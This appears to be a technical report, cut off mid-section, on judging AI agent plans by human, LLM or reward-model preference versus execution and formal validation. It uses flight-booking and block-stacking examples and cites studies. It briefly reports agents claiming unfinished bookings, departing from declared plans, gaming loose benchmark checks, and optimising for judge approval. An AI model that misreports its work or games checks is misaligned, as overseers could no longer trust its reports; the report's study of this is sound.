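# Judging agent plans by human or model preference: what the judgements measure and what they miss

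## Plans, judges and what a valid measurement would be

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or an airline's booking system, to work towards a goal over many steps. Agents often write a plan before they act, and developers want to know whether the plan is good before they spend money or take risks on it. The cheapest way to find out is to show two plans to a person or another language model and ask which is better, or to show one plan and ask for a score. Developers use these judgements to rank planning systems, to pick the plan an agent will follow, and to train the next model. How far these uses are justified depends on which features of a plan influence the judgements, and on whether the favoured plans work when someone carries them out.

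### What there is to judge

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu et al., 2025), a study of people solving problems with the help of written plans, uses a textbook definition from earlier planning research. It defines a plan as a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal conditions hold. Read strictly, this definition means that a failed plan is not a plan, which leaves nothing to evaluate. Judging plans therefore requires a weaker definition, in which a plan is a sequence of steps written before acting and meant to reach a stated goal.

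The person or agent that carries out the plan is the executor. The record of what the executor did and observed is the trajectory, and the state of the world at the end is the result. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference between trajectory and result with a flight booking. The agent may say at the end that it has booked the flight, but the result is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A judge who reads only the trajectory may believe the agent even if no reservation exists.

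Agents also often depart from the plans they declare. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans and then act with the plan in view, choosing one action at a time. A rule-based program checked whether the planned steps appeared in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. Across four benchmarks, the agents kept the order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the kind of task. They followed long plans least often. On Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, DeepSeek-V4 followed 73% of its shortest plans and 6% of those with more than ten steps.

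So whether a run succeeds or fails is weak evidence about the plan unless somebody checks that the executor followed it. A plan has a success rate only with a given executor, and the choice of executor matters a great deal. When Oota and colleagues swapped the generic executor for ones that enforce the declared kind of plan, task success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, rose from 0.48 to 0.92. Some of that gain may not come from following plans more closely, because the best executor there runs several candidate plans and keeps the most promising run.

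Human judges may be crowd workers, who compare plans for pay and usually have no special knowledge or stake in the outcome; experts, who know the domain; or users, who will act on the plan or live with its consequences. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare plans, trajectories or results. A reward model is trained to score text, usually on past preference judgements, and returns a single number. Balepur and colleagues compared the judgements of users, GPT-4o as an LLM judge, and six reward models on the same pairs of plans. Because the order of presentation can sway an LLM judge, they showed GPT-4o each pair in both orders and recorded a preference only when it picked the same plan both times.

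*PlanGenLLMs*, a survey of language-model planners (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), finds that the usual test of a plan is to run or check it in a simulated environment. Plans often can't be tested this way. Researchers turn to human judges where no automatic verifier exists, or where a task is so open-ended that many different plans would do. They use LLM judges in the same cases because these are faster and cheaper than people. Judges are therefore used mostly where it is hardest to find out whether they are right.

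Judges either give a single plan an absolute rating, say from 1 to 5, or make a pairwise choice of the better of two plans, sometimes with a tie allowed. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. The site uses pairwise voting because it is difficult to get a large crowd to grade consistently on one scale. Pairwise voting produces a winner even when both answers are bad, so the site offers a "both are bad" button, which many pairwise set-ups lack.

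### Four qualities and one flight

A "good" plan can mean at least four things. Feasibility is whether the executor can carry out each step in the actual environment. Completeness is whether the steps, if carried out, achieve every part of the goal. Efficiency is how little time, money or effort the plan uses to reach the goal. Plausibility is how likely the plan seems to work to a reader who has not tried it. Plausibility is the only one of the four that depends on the reader as well as the plan, and the only one that a judge can be sure of observing before anyone acts on the plan.

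Other authors divide the criteria differently and sometimes use the same words with different meanings. Wei and colleagues use six criteria: completeness, executability, optimality, representation, generalization and efficiency. Their executability is close to feasibility. Their completeness is a property of the planner, not of a single plan. A complete planner finds a valid plan where one exists and recognises when none does. They call a plan correct if it reaches its goal, and they treat correctness as independent of executability, since a plan can obey every rule of its environment and still miss the goal, or reach the goal on paper through steps too coarse for a robot to perform. Optimality, which means the best possible plan for the goal, is the nearest match to efficiency as defined here. Wei and colleagues use "efficiency" for the resources needed to produce the plan, measured in model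 calls, text length and model size. Representation concerns the format of inputs and plans, and generalization concerns unfamiliar problems. The list has no counterpart to plausibility, which is reasonable for a survey of what planners can do, but plausibility is indispensable for studying what judges see.

An invented example shows how the four differ. A traveller has paid $380 for a Tuesday flight but needs to fly on Thursday instead. An agent must move the flight and keep the traveller's total spending, including the old ticket, under $600. A new Thursday ticket costs $450.

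Plan A has five tidy steps: open the booking, cancel it and collect the refund, search for Thursday flights, buy the cheapest, and send the traveller the confirmation. Plan B has seven: open the booking, read the fare rules, use them to decide whether to cancel or pay for a change, search for Thursday flights, add up the total and stop if it reaches $600, switch flights, and check that the new reservation exists. The fare is not refundable, but the airline will change the ticket for a $90 fee plus the $70 difference in fare.

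| Quality | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Fails at the second step: there is no refund to collect | The agent can carry out every step |
| Completeness | Moves the flight, but the total is $830 | Moves the flight for $540 |
| Efficiency | Two steps fewer, $290 dearer | Two steps more, $290 cheaper |
| Plausibility | High, for a reader who doesn't stop at the word "refund" | High for a wary reader, fussy to a hurried one |

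Even the efficiency row is open to dispute. *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (2024) counts wasted steps as a fault in an otherwise feasible plan. On that reading, Plan A has no efficiency to compare because it never reaches the goal.

Judges asked which plan is better will choose differently depending on what they value. One who counts steps picks A, and one who knows airlines picks B. One who rewards clean writing probably picks A, and one who wants the traveller on Thursday's plane within budget picks B. All four have answered the question, because it didn't specify a quality to judge. The fare rule determines most of the entries in the table, but it appears in neither plan. If the ticket had been refundable, both plans would have cost $450 and A would have taken fewer steps.

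A judge who doesn't know the fare rule can still reason about it. If nine in ten such tickets are refundable, Plan A costs $450 nine times in ten and $830 otherwise, an average of $488. Plan B averages $459 and never exceeds the budget, so its two extra steps seem worthwhile. This reasoning is a forecast about fares and fees, whereas a judge who just finds A neater has made no forecast. Both judges answer with a single letter, which doesn't show whether a forecast was behind it.

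Naming the quality in the question helps somewhat. Balepur and colleagues asked their users which plan would help them answer more accurately and quickly. This is far better than asking "which is better?", but each user still has to decide how to trade accuracy against speed. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 61% defined their target as a composite, a concept with several parts. They recommend measuring those parts separately.

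### What a set of choices reveals

Researchers usually turn many pairwise choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives each plan a number *u* and assumes that the probability of a judge choosing A over B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A) - u(B))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the two plans have equal *u*, the probability is 50%. It rises to about 73% if the first plan's *u* is higher by 1, and about 88% if it is higher by 2. Adding the same constant to every *u* leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the analyst fixes one *u* at zero, as Chiang and colleagues do, and searches for the values that make the observed votes most likely. Developers commonly train reward models with the same formula.

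What is *u*? It is whatever drives the choices. If 73 judges in 100 choose Plan A, the fitted lead is about 1, whether those judges admired its brevity, overlooked the refund or were thinking of an airline that does give refunds. One could write *u* as a weighted sum,

$$u = w_F F + w_C C + w_E E + w_P P$$

with a term for each of the four qualities, but a single pair of plans yields one difference and there are four weights to find. Endless combinations fit equally well. Only a collection of pairs in which the qualities vary separately could pin the weights down. More votes on the same pair don't help either: they narrow the uncertainty around *u* without identifying it. Chiang and colleagues point out that, with a suitable correction, the usual confidence intervals hold up even where the Bradley–Terry formula is not a true description of the voters. That is a useful property for a leaderboard.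 It also means that a narrow interval is no sign that anyone has understood the votes.

### Two kinds of validity

Psychologists developed measurement theory for things like intelligence and personality, and two of its concepts apply to judgements of plans. Construct validity is whether a measure responds to the quality its users claim it measures. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) defines criterion validity as whether the score correlates with an external standard and, in its predictive form, whether it forecasts real performance. For plans, the natural standard is task success, meaning that the executor reached the goal according to a stated check on the result.

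A measure can have either kind of validity without the other. If a judge tracked plausibility perfectly, their ratings would have construct validity as a measure of plausibility but might not predict success at all. A program that only counted steps might predict success rather well on tasks where long plans tend to fail, without measuring feasibility.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a two-part test of construct validity. A judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone, and change it when a small edit alters that quality. Most earlier work on LLM judges covers only the first part, which a judge that always gave the same verdict would pass. The researchers applied both parts to seven LLM judges that decided whether a scientific claim overreached its evidence, with human annotators establishing which edits mattered.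 The judges kept their verdict under 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it under only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

The figures for claims about evidence don't transfer to plans, but the test does. A judge's verdict should change if the step that reads the fare rules is deleted from Plan B, but not if the steps are put in a different typeface.

Criterion validity depends on having a sound criterion. Task success is the best one available for most of the evidence on plans, but the checks used to measure it can be wrong. Caban cites an examination of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. Checks can also fail an agent that did well. Anthropic describes its model Opus 4.5 "failing" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

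### Reading the numbers

Studies of judges often report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the plan that did better. Guessing gives 50%, and researchers often count a tie as half a correct answer. Small samples need care because a judge who guesses at random on 150 pairs will score anywhere between about 42% and 58% in 95% of samples.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges after allowing for luck. With *p*ₒ as the share of items on which they agree and *p*ₑ as the share expected by chance,

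$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If two judges each approve 90% of plans, they would agree on 82% by chance alone (both approving 81% and both rejecting 1%), so an observed agreement of 88% gives a kappa, which corrects for chance, of only 0.33. When the judges choose between two plans and each side wins half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and an observed agreement of 68% gives a kappa of 0.36. Caban notes that kappa fits only designs where the same two judges rate every item, and that the popular labels for its values ("moderate" above 0.41, "substantial" above 0.61) come from behavioural science and have no special authority for AI. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation in his survey, 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic.

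A correlation coefficient, *r*, suits ratings on a scale. It runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear fit to the other explains. An *r* of 0.3 between ratings and success therefore leaves 91% of the variation in success unexplained. *r* doesn't depend on the overall level of the ratings, so it stays the same if a judge rates every plan two points too high.

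Kappa, like any measure of agreement between judges, has a more basic limit, because agreement sets a maximum for the judges' average accuracy but no minimum. If two judges agree on 68% of pairs, at least one of them is wrong on the other 32%, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 84%. If they agree on every pair, both may be right every time or wrong every time. Ten judges who all overlook the refund will choose Plan A unanimously. Inferring accuracy from agreement requires assuming that judges err independently, and judges who all prefer tidy plans do not. In Balepur and colleagues' study, users and GPT-4o agreed on 67% of the maths pairs and 69% of the trivia pairs, though neither did much better than chance at picking the plan that helped people more.

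Such shared preferences are well documented. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that both human and LLM judges shift towards answers with fake references or rich formatting, whether or not the answers are correct. Chen and colleagues found that simple predictors using only surface form could reproduce between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public collections. The predictors matched 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a well-known set of chatbot comparisons, so a judge could agree with many of those votes without understanding the answers.

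Better judges don't necessarily fix the problem, because the question they are given may be wrong. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an evaluation of a system of cooperating agents. The evaluators wanted to count the falsehoods that agents asserted, but the question they gave their LLM judge covered any incompatible statement, including an agent's report that a teammate had made a mistake. Three capable judges, scored the same way, reproduced the error.

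## Three views of what a judgement on a plan is worth

Researchers and developers disagree about how much these weaknesses matter. Some think a person's preference is what should be measured, and that an automatic check is a poor substitute. Others count a plan as good only if carrying it out reaches the goal, regardless of what readers thought of it. A third group expects judges to become reliable once they have specific questions and the evidence to answer them. Few people hold any of these views strictly, but each rests on different assumptions about judges, most of which can be tested.

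### Preference is the right measure

An automatic checker is a program that inspects the result of a task and returns pass or fail. Many tasks have no such checker. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) argues that a checker written in advance encodes its author's notion of success, whereas whether open-ended computer work is acceptable often depends on the person who asked for it. Suppose a checker for the flight example tests for a Thursday reservation with a total under $600. It will pass a 5 a.m. departure with two changes, which the traveller may refuse. The checker's author could add a rule about departure times, but the next traveller might be glad of a cheap early flight.

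Kovuru and Jannu have an interest in the argument because they run an arena for comparing agents. Users submit tasks, and two agents carry out each task at the same time on identical virtual desktops. Users then choose between the outcomes without knowing which agent produced which. The figures in Kovuru and Jannu's paper are illustrations, not measurements. Their reasoning also concerns completed runs rather than plans. Users in the arena watch replays of both runs and inspect both results, while the reader of a plan has no replay or result to examine.

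A study of day planning gives better support, because the judges were looking at plans for their own day. *Human-Centered Planning* (Li, Kamra and colleagues, 2023) compared a planner built on a language model with a symbolic planner, which searches for a schedule that satisfies explicit constraints. The language model wrote a schedule, a program listed the constraints the schedule broke, and the model tried again. On 100 invented users, the GPT-4 version averaged 97.1% on five measures of correctness, such as whether events overlapped or had the right length, and the symbolic planner averaged 99.1%.

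Yet one of the symbolic planner's schedules, which satisfied every constraint, put lunch at 8:30 and dinner at 10:30 in the morning. The constraints required only that dinner come after meditation and before 7:30 in the evening, and the planner schedules events as early as possible. A checker that tested only the written constraints would have given this schedule a perfect score.

Li and colleagues then ran 40 sessions in which people entered their own events, got a schedule from each planner, asked for changes by chat and said whether they liked the final version. Users gave the language-model planner 31 favourable judgements out of 44 (70.5%) and the symbolic planner 17 out of 42 (40.5%). More than a third of the users' 113 requests were open-ended, such as fitting in meal breaks. On those, the language-model planner satisfied users 29 times in 40, compared with 18 for the symbolic planner.

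Absurd mealtimes probably don't explain the difference. The symbolic planner in these sessions was an improved version that used a language model to set sensible limits on each event. On the users' own events, it broke 15.7% of a list of commonsense limits, close to the GPT-4 planner's 14.1%. It was much worse at conversation, because it could act only on requests that fitted its constraint language. Even on requests with a clear meaning, it pleased users on only 24 of 59, against 36 of 59 for the GPT-4 planner. So the users were partly judging the conversation, and none of them judged a plan after living through the day. Still, they knew things about their habits and tastes that no one had written down, and according to the preference view, a checker will miss these.

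Asking people is slow and expensive, so researchers soon used language models instead. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, trained and tested agents on more than 16,000 APIs, the interfaces through which programs use online services. They saw no way to write an answer key, because the services change over time and a request can have endless correct solutions. For their evaluator, ToolEval, they gave ChatGPT one trajectory and asked whether the agent had completed the task, or gave it two and asked which was better. They asked each question at least four times and took the majority answer. ChatGPT's answers matched those of human annotators on 87.1% of the pass labels and 80.3% of the comparisons.

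The same researchers were surprised to find that human experts often disagreed about which run was better. One expert might prefer an agent that got its answer quickly from a few calls, and another an agent that tried everything and cross-checked the results. ToolEval's written instructions settled this in advance by favouring runs that tried more of the potentially useful APIs. A preference judge can therefore encode its author's idea of success, just as a checker does, unless the judge is the user who made the request.

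*StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found a more serious fault. The same model attempted the same 200 tasks by two methods, one that follows a single line of reasoning and one that can backtrack and try alternatives. In the first run of each, the ChatGPT judge labelled 23 tasks unsolvable under the single-line method and 68 under backtracking, and the scoring rule counted every unsolvable task as a pass. Backtracking therefore raised the pass rate from 33.0% to 50.5%, even though the number of answers the judge classed as solving the task fell from 19 to 17.

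Guo and colleagues kept only the tasks that a vote of three stronger models found solvable, which cut the set from 1,100 to 765, and they replaced the judge with GPT-4 Turbo. On 50 human-labelled comparisons, the old judge was right 56% of the time, little better than chance, and the new one was right 78% of the time. With so few comparisons, the new judge's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 65% to 87%. The three models used to filter tasks also made mistakes, matching human labels of solvability only 71% to 82% of the time. Qin and colleagues' 80.3% came from a different sample, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other, but the original figure evidently did not guarantee a stable benchmark.

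Others found that the comparisons missed things users had explicitly requested. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ToolPlanner*, kept ToolEval's comparisons but added a separate check on whether the agent had used the tools named in the instruction. An agent can still produce a reasonable answer without using those tools.

There is still a case for asking users themselves, even if their stand-ins are poor. A more serious objection is that people can judge a plan only by what they can see. A traveller may well like Plan A on reading it, but will like it much less when the refund fails to arrive. If plans are to be judged by preference, the traveller's preference after the trip should surely count for more than the preference on reading, which is only a forecast of it. Defenders can reply that developers should ask users afterwards, as the arena does. That is reasonable, but by then someone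 has already spent money and taken risks that a judgement in advance might have avoided.

### A plan is good only if carrying it out reaches the goal

Readers judge plans leniently when nobody is about to carry them out. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues complained that people evaluating everyday plans often gave the benefit of the doubt to plausible plans that were impossible to execute. They distinguish between knowing which actions are available and arranging those actions so that none blocks or undoes another. A written wedding plan can show plenty of knowledge about weddings without containing a workable order of events, and a reader who doesn't have to carry it out may never notice.

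Their own evidence of human error is slight. They gave 48 people block-stacking puzzles with solutions from GPT-4, and three people accepted wrong solutions. But the puzzles were easy (39 of 50 people in a companion study solved them without help), and a plan is presumably easier to check if readers could have written it themselves.

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) propose a design in response to this complaint. A language model proposes a plan, several external critics each check a different aspect of it, and the model revises the plan based on their feedback. A critic is "sound" if it never passes a plan that breaks the rules it checks. With sound critics, the system never releases a plan that breaks those rules. Poor suggestions from the model can only slow the system down or leave it without an answer.

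Kambhampati and colleagues doubt that a model can reliably check its own plans. People who favour self-checking usually assume that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Kambhampati and colleagues agree that this is true of many algorithms, but see no reason to expect good checking from a system that retrieves approximate matches from memory. They tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, a puzzle in which connected points must have different colours, and found it no better at checking solutions than at producing them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and went on to wrong ones. By contrast, when Valmeekam and colleagues sent GPT-4 error reports from an external validator, it repaired 41 of 50 failed block-stacking plans within 15 rounds.

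### How a validator checks a plan

Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on top of A. A robot arm can hold one block at a time. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. One four-step plan is to pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, and stack it on B. This plan builds the tower from the bottom up and seems to have no wasted steps.

A validator needs a formal description of the problem, usually in PDDL, a standard language for planning tasks. For each action, the description lists preconditions (facts that must hold before the executor can take the action) and effects (facts that the action makes true or false). Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) publish such a description for block puzzles in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. In their puzzles, the arm can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and the block is on the table with nothing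 on top of it. It can stack a block only if it is holding that block and nothing is on top of the target block.

The validator starts from the facts of the initial state and works through the plan. B is clear and on the table and the arm is empty, so the arm can pick up B. The validator deletes those facts and records that the arm is holding B. C is clear, so the arm can put B on C, which leaves the arm empty again. The next step is to pick up A, but C is still on A, and B is now on C. The validator stops and reports the failed step and the missing fact, "A is clear".

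A plan that works has to move C first:

| Step | What must hold beforehand | Blocks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear, arm is empty | Arm holds C; A and B on the table |
| Put C down | Arm holds C | A, B and C on the table |
| Pick up B | B is clear and on the table, arm is empty | Arm holds B; A and C on the table |
| Stack B on C | Arm holds B, C is clear | B on C; A on the table |
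| Pick up A | A is clear and on the table, arm is empty | Arm holds A; B on C |
| Stack A on B | Arm holds A, B is clear | A on B, B on C |

After the last step, the validator applies the goal test, which checks whether every fact in the goal holds. Here both do, so the plan is valid. A plan can meet every precondition and still fail this test. If the arm unstacks C, puts it down and stacks A on B, each step is possible, but B is not on C at the end. In this report's terms, that plan is feasible but incomplete, while the tempting four-step plan isn't feasible.

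In symbols, a state *s* is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. If the preconditions of action *a* are all in *s*, the next state is

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

where del(*a*) is the set of facts that the action makes false and add(*a*) the set that it makes true. The plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state contains the whole goal. No step of this calculation depends on how the plan reads.

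### What validation has found

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues applied this kind of check to 1,800 agent episodes. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary prose, each with a hidden formal description, and made ten unsolvable. Three of the five task families were standard puzzles, and the two new ones were assigning traffic to computer servers and placing patients in hospital wards. Four models attempted every task, using six ways of prompting for a complete plan and three designs for a step-by-step agent.

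The best combination for writing complete plans produced valid ones for 31 of the 40 solvable tasks. Between 46% and 64% of plans for solvable tasks contained an impossible action, depending on the prompting method. These plans made up 89% of the failures. Plans that contained only possible actions but didn't reach the goal were much rarer, at 2.5% to 9%. For these models and puzzles, then, a judge would have needed above all to be good at spotting impossible actions.

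Agents did worse when they acted step by step. The best agent completed 16 of the 40 solvable tasks, even though any agent could have written a full plan first and then followed it. An impossible action ended the episode, and agents could check the current state at any time, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions. They also recognised an unsolvable task in only 32 of 360 episodes. This last failure is a problem for pairwise judging without a "both are bad" option, because every plan for an impossible goal is worthless.

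The success rates don't describe current models. The researchers chose models without long reasoning (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions) because the prompting methods they tested date from the time of such models. They also ran each combination only once.

Older failure rates need even more care because newer models can score much higher. When Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that language models could not plan by themselves, GPT-4 was producing valid plans for about 12% of test problems. On block puzzles whose actions had misleading names, it solved one problem in 600 without a worked example. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, without help from a planning program, averaged about 97% across test sets that included these renamed puzzles.

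The claim that language models cannot plan is now false. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder problems, some with hundreds of blocks, and generated new ones that no model could have seen in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360, and the best conventional planning program solved 234. With every name replaced by a random string, Gemini still solved 231; GPT-3.5 had solved none.

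The case for external checking still holds because it doesn't depend on models being bad at planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro found no valid plan for 115 of the problems, and Corrêa and colleagues could tell its successes from its failures because they ran every plan through a validator. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, which few people could check by eye, so unaided human judgement may become less useful as models plan better. The implication for model judges is less clear. Kambhampati and colleagues found that GPT-4 checked plans about as well as it wrote them. If the same is true of newer models, their gains in planning should have made them better judges too, but planning scores alone can't confirm this.

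### What a validator takes on trust

Formal checking can show only that a plan works in the world as somebody has described it. *Grading the Graders* (2026), a survey of ways to verify language-model reasoning, makes this point about the most rigorous method it covers, which uses the proof-checking language Lean. Lean checks each proof, but a language model wrote the statements to be proved and decided which cases they cover.

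The flight example has the same weakness. Suppose that, in the formal description, anyone with a booking can cancel it for a refund. Plan A then meets every precondition and passes the goal test, but the traveller still ends up $230 over budget. The validator has correctly checked the plan against a description that misstates the airline's rules. The half-past-ten dinner is similar, except that the missing fact was about what people want from dinner.

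Checking a single plan takes little work when a good description already exists, but writing the description is often hard, and some forms of checking are demanding too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing safe behaviour, notes that model checking, which explores all the states a system could reach, becomes impractical as plans grow longer and involve more kinds of action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up realism to make every action checkable. Their tasks have no chance events, hidden facts or other agents.

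People who hold the outcome view can drop the formal description and run the plan instead. This requires a safe place to run it and a reliable check on the result, and the faulty airline tests described earlier show that the check can be wrong. A user's goal, such as a pleasant day or a sensible research project, may also be too imprecise to test.

### Judgement becomes valid when it has structure and evidence

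A third view is that judges fail because the question "which is better?" doesn't specify which quality to judge, and because they usually lack the facts to assess one. On this view, a bad verdict is often a reasonable response to a poorly posed question. The reader who prefers Plan A would change their mind after learning just one fact, that the ticket is non-refundable.

The remedy, then, is to ask the judge specific questions instead of a general one: can the agent carry out this step under this fare, does the plan cover every part of the request, and what will it cost? The judge should also have the airline's rules, a plan known to work, or a way to look things up. Such a judge doesn't need a formal description of the whole world, so the method could extend to tasks that a validator can't handle. It can also cover matters of taste if the user supplies the criteria.

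This position partly resembles the design of Kambhampati and colleagues, whose critics also specialise in different aspects of a plan. But they want those critics to be sound verifiers wherever possible, while supporters of structured judgement will accept a language model as a critic if it has a narrow question and the relevant facts.

One result from the 1,800 episodes shows why the facts might matter. In one agent design, a second copy of the model reviewed each proposed action before it took effect. With the reviewer, impossible actions ended 66% of the episodes on solvable tasks, compared with 67% without it, and the agent ran out of steps in 15% of episodes, up from 0.6%. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that the reviewer read the same history as the acting model and couldn't check the current state. A supporter of structured judgement would say that the reviewer lacked the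 information that makes review useful. That explanation fits the result, but the experiment didn't test it with a better-informed reviewer.

Preference advocates object that whoever writes a checker's criteria decides what counts as success, and that objection also applies to this position. Criteria may also not make up for a weak judge. ToolEval's judge had six criteria and the full record of each run, but it did poorly on comparisons until Guo and colleagues replaced it with a stronger model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* warns that when a model reviews its own work, it can justify an unsafe plan as well as produce one. More criteria may just give such a model more opportunities to be persuasive.

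The more evidence a judge gathers, the less time and money judging saves compared with carrying out the plan. A judge who looks up the fare rules, searches for Thursday flights and adds up the total has already done much of Plan B. Structured judgement is therefore most attractive when a little evidence makes a large difference to the judgement.

### The questions that divide the views

Resolving the dispute depends first on what judges respond to when they choose between plans. If they mostly respond to feasibility and completeness, a simple preference may be good enough. If they mostly respond to plausibility, defenders of the preference view have to explain why a choice based on appearances should count. It also matters whether the chosen plans succeed more often, both when people use the plans themselves and when agents carry them out. The better the judgements predict success, the weaker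 the case for insisting on execution every time.

Developers who replace people with language models also need to know whether the two make different errors, since a mixed panel would be worthwhile if they do. Supporters of structured judgement most need to know whether rubrics, reference plans and gathered evidence improve accuracy enough to justify using them.

An accurate judge may become less accurate once developers select plans by the judge's scores, or train a planner on approval instead of outcomes. Both practices favour whatever raises the score, including any feature that the judge wrongly rewards. Anyone who holds one of the three views therefore has to say whether a judgement that works on ordinary plans will still work on plans optimised to score well.

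## Which qualities a choice between two plans reflects

To find out which quality decides a choice, researchers can look for pairs of plans that differ in only one quality, or ask judges about one quality by name. Asking is easier but tells researchers less, because a judge who can recognise an efficient plan when asked about efficiency may give it little weight when asked only which plan is better.

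### Efficiency

The most careful evidence on efficiency uses both methods. In *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) at the ride-hailing company Didi Global set out to measure how much unnecessary effort goes into a successful ride booking. They had 24 language models act as booking agents for a simulated customer, with 26 tools for jobs such as looking up addresses, estimating journey times and cancelling rides. The conversations were in Chinese.

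Each agent attempted 58 tasks three times, and a panel of three other language models judged which attempts had succeeded. The researchers then paired successful trajectories from the same task and asked annotators which was more efficient. Annotators read both transcripts without knowing which models had produced them, though they knew that both agents had succeeded. They could call a tie. The researchers told them to ignore tone and politeness and look only for redundant tool calls and avoidable conversation.

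Comparing only successes matters because failed runs can be short. An agent that gives up after two messages looks efficient, and a judge might reward it for brevity or punish it for failing. If both agents succeed, feasibility and completeness should be equal, so in the weighted sum introduced earlier their terms cancel:

$$u(A) - u(B) = w_E\,(E_A - E_B) + w_P\,(P_A - P_B)$$

Comparing plans for the same task also prevents a plan for a simple trip from looking more efficient than a plan for an errand with three stops. How plausible each plan sounds still affects the choice, and telling annotators to ignore tone presumably reduces this effect without removing it.

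To decide how much effort a task needs, Han and colleagues had people do the agents' job with the same tools and the same simulated customer. The median person's number of tool calls and turns (messages to the customer) became the reference for that task. Anything above it is excess, and the cost of a trajectory is

$$C = a\,e_{\text{tool}} + b\,e_{\text{turn}}$$

where the two *e* terms count excess tool calls and excess turns. The Bradley–Terry formula then applies with *u* = −*C*, so the trajectory with the lower cost is more likely to win.

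The researchers fitted *a* and *b* to 320 votes on 44 of the tasks, and got 0.12 for a tool call and 0.24 for a turn. An extra turn therefore counts against a trajectory about twice as much as an extra tool call, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 3.0 times. Either one alone has a small effect. If two trajectories differ by one turn, the model predicts that annotators will choose the shorter one 56% of the time, and if they differ by one tool call, 53%. For a difference of four turns, the prediction is 73%. Turns plausibly matter more because a customer has to read and answer a message but never sees a tool call.

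Efficiency in this sense varies a good deal between agents that succeed equally often. On the 14 tasks held back for testing, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both succeeded in 88.1% of attempts. On a scale where 1 means no excess effort, their successful runs averaged 0.80 and 0.69 respectively.

The researchers also collected 80 votes on the held-back tasks, of which 75 expressed a preference. The fitted costs predicted these with very uneven accuracy:

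| Held-out pairs | Number | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs with a preference | 75 | 78.7% |
| Turns differ | 53 | 90.6% |
| Turns differ by more than three | 41 | 100% |
| Turns differ by three or fewer | 12 | 58.3% |
| Only tool calls differ | 22 | 50.0% |

So annotators reliably notice an agent that talks far too much. The table gives less support to the two-to-one weighting of turns and tool calls. The fitted weights predict 59 of the 75 preferences, while a rule that counts turns and tool calls equally predicts 58. A rule that compares turns first, and uses tool calls only to break ties, predicts 60.

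When two trajectories differed only in tool calls, annotators chose the one with fewer calls 11 times and the one with more 11 times. These choices weren't guesses, since a second annotator who labelled 23 such pairs agreed with the first on 78% of them (a kappa of 0.66). The fitted costs matched the two annotators' choices on only 52% and 61% of the pairs, so the annotators evidently saw something in the transcripts that a count of tool calls leaves out.

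Han and colleagues examined the 11 pairs in which annotators preferred the trajectory with more calls, and found that the extra calls were mostly useful checks in all of them. In one pair, the agents planned a sightseeing circuit with 28 and 20 calls. The agent that made 28 used 18 of them to check travel times between stops before it committed to an order. In another pair, the customer asked for a male driver who didn't smoke, and then the time of the trip changed. The agent that made ten calls applied the request again to both bookings, while the one that made five dropped it.

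This last pair is a problem for the design, because an agent that drops a request hasn't done the whole job, even though the panel passed it. The panel's verdicts matched a human's on 90.7% of 75 trajectories, so a few such cases are to be expected. Completeness seems to have influenced annotators even though the researchers tried to hold it constant and asked about something else.

Most of these pairs have a single vote, usually from the same main annotator, and the annotators were employees and interns whose jobs include labelling data, not passengers waiting for a car. More importantly, they were asked about efficiency, so their votes show what people count as inefficient but not how much inefficiency would matter to someone asked simply which agent did better.

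### Completeness

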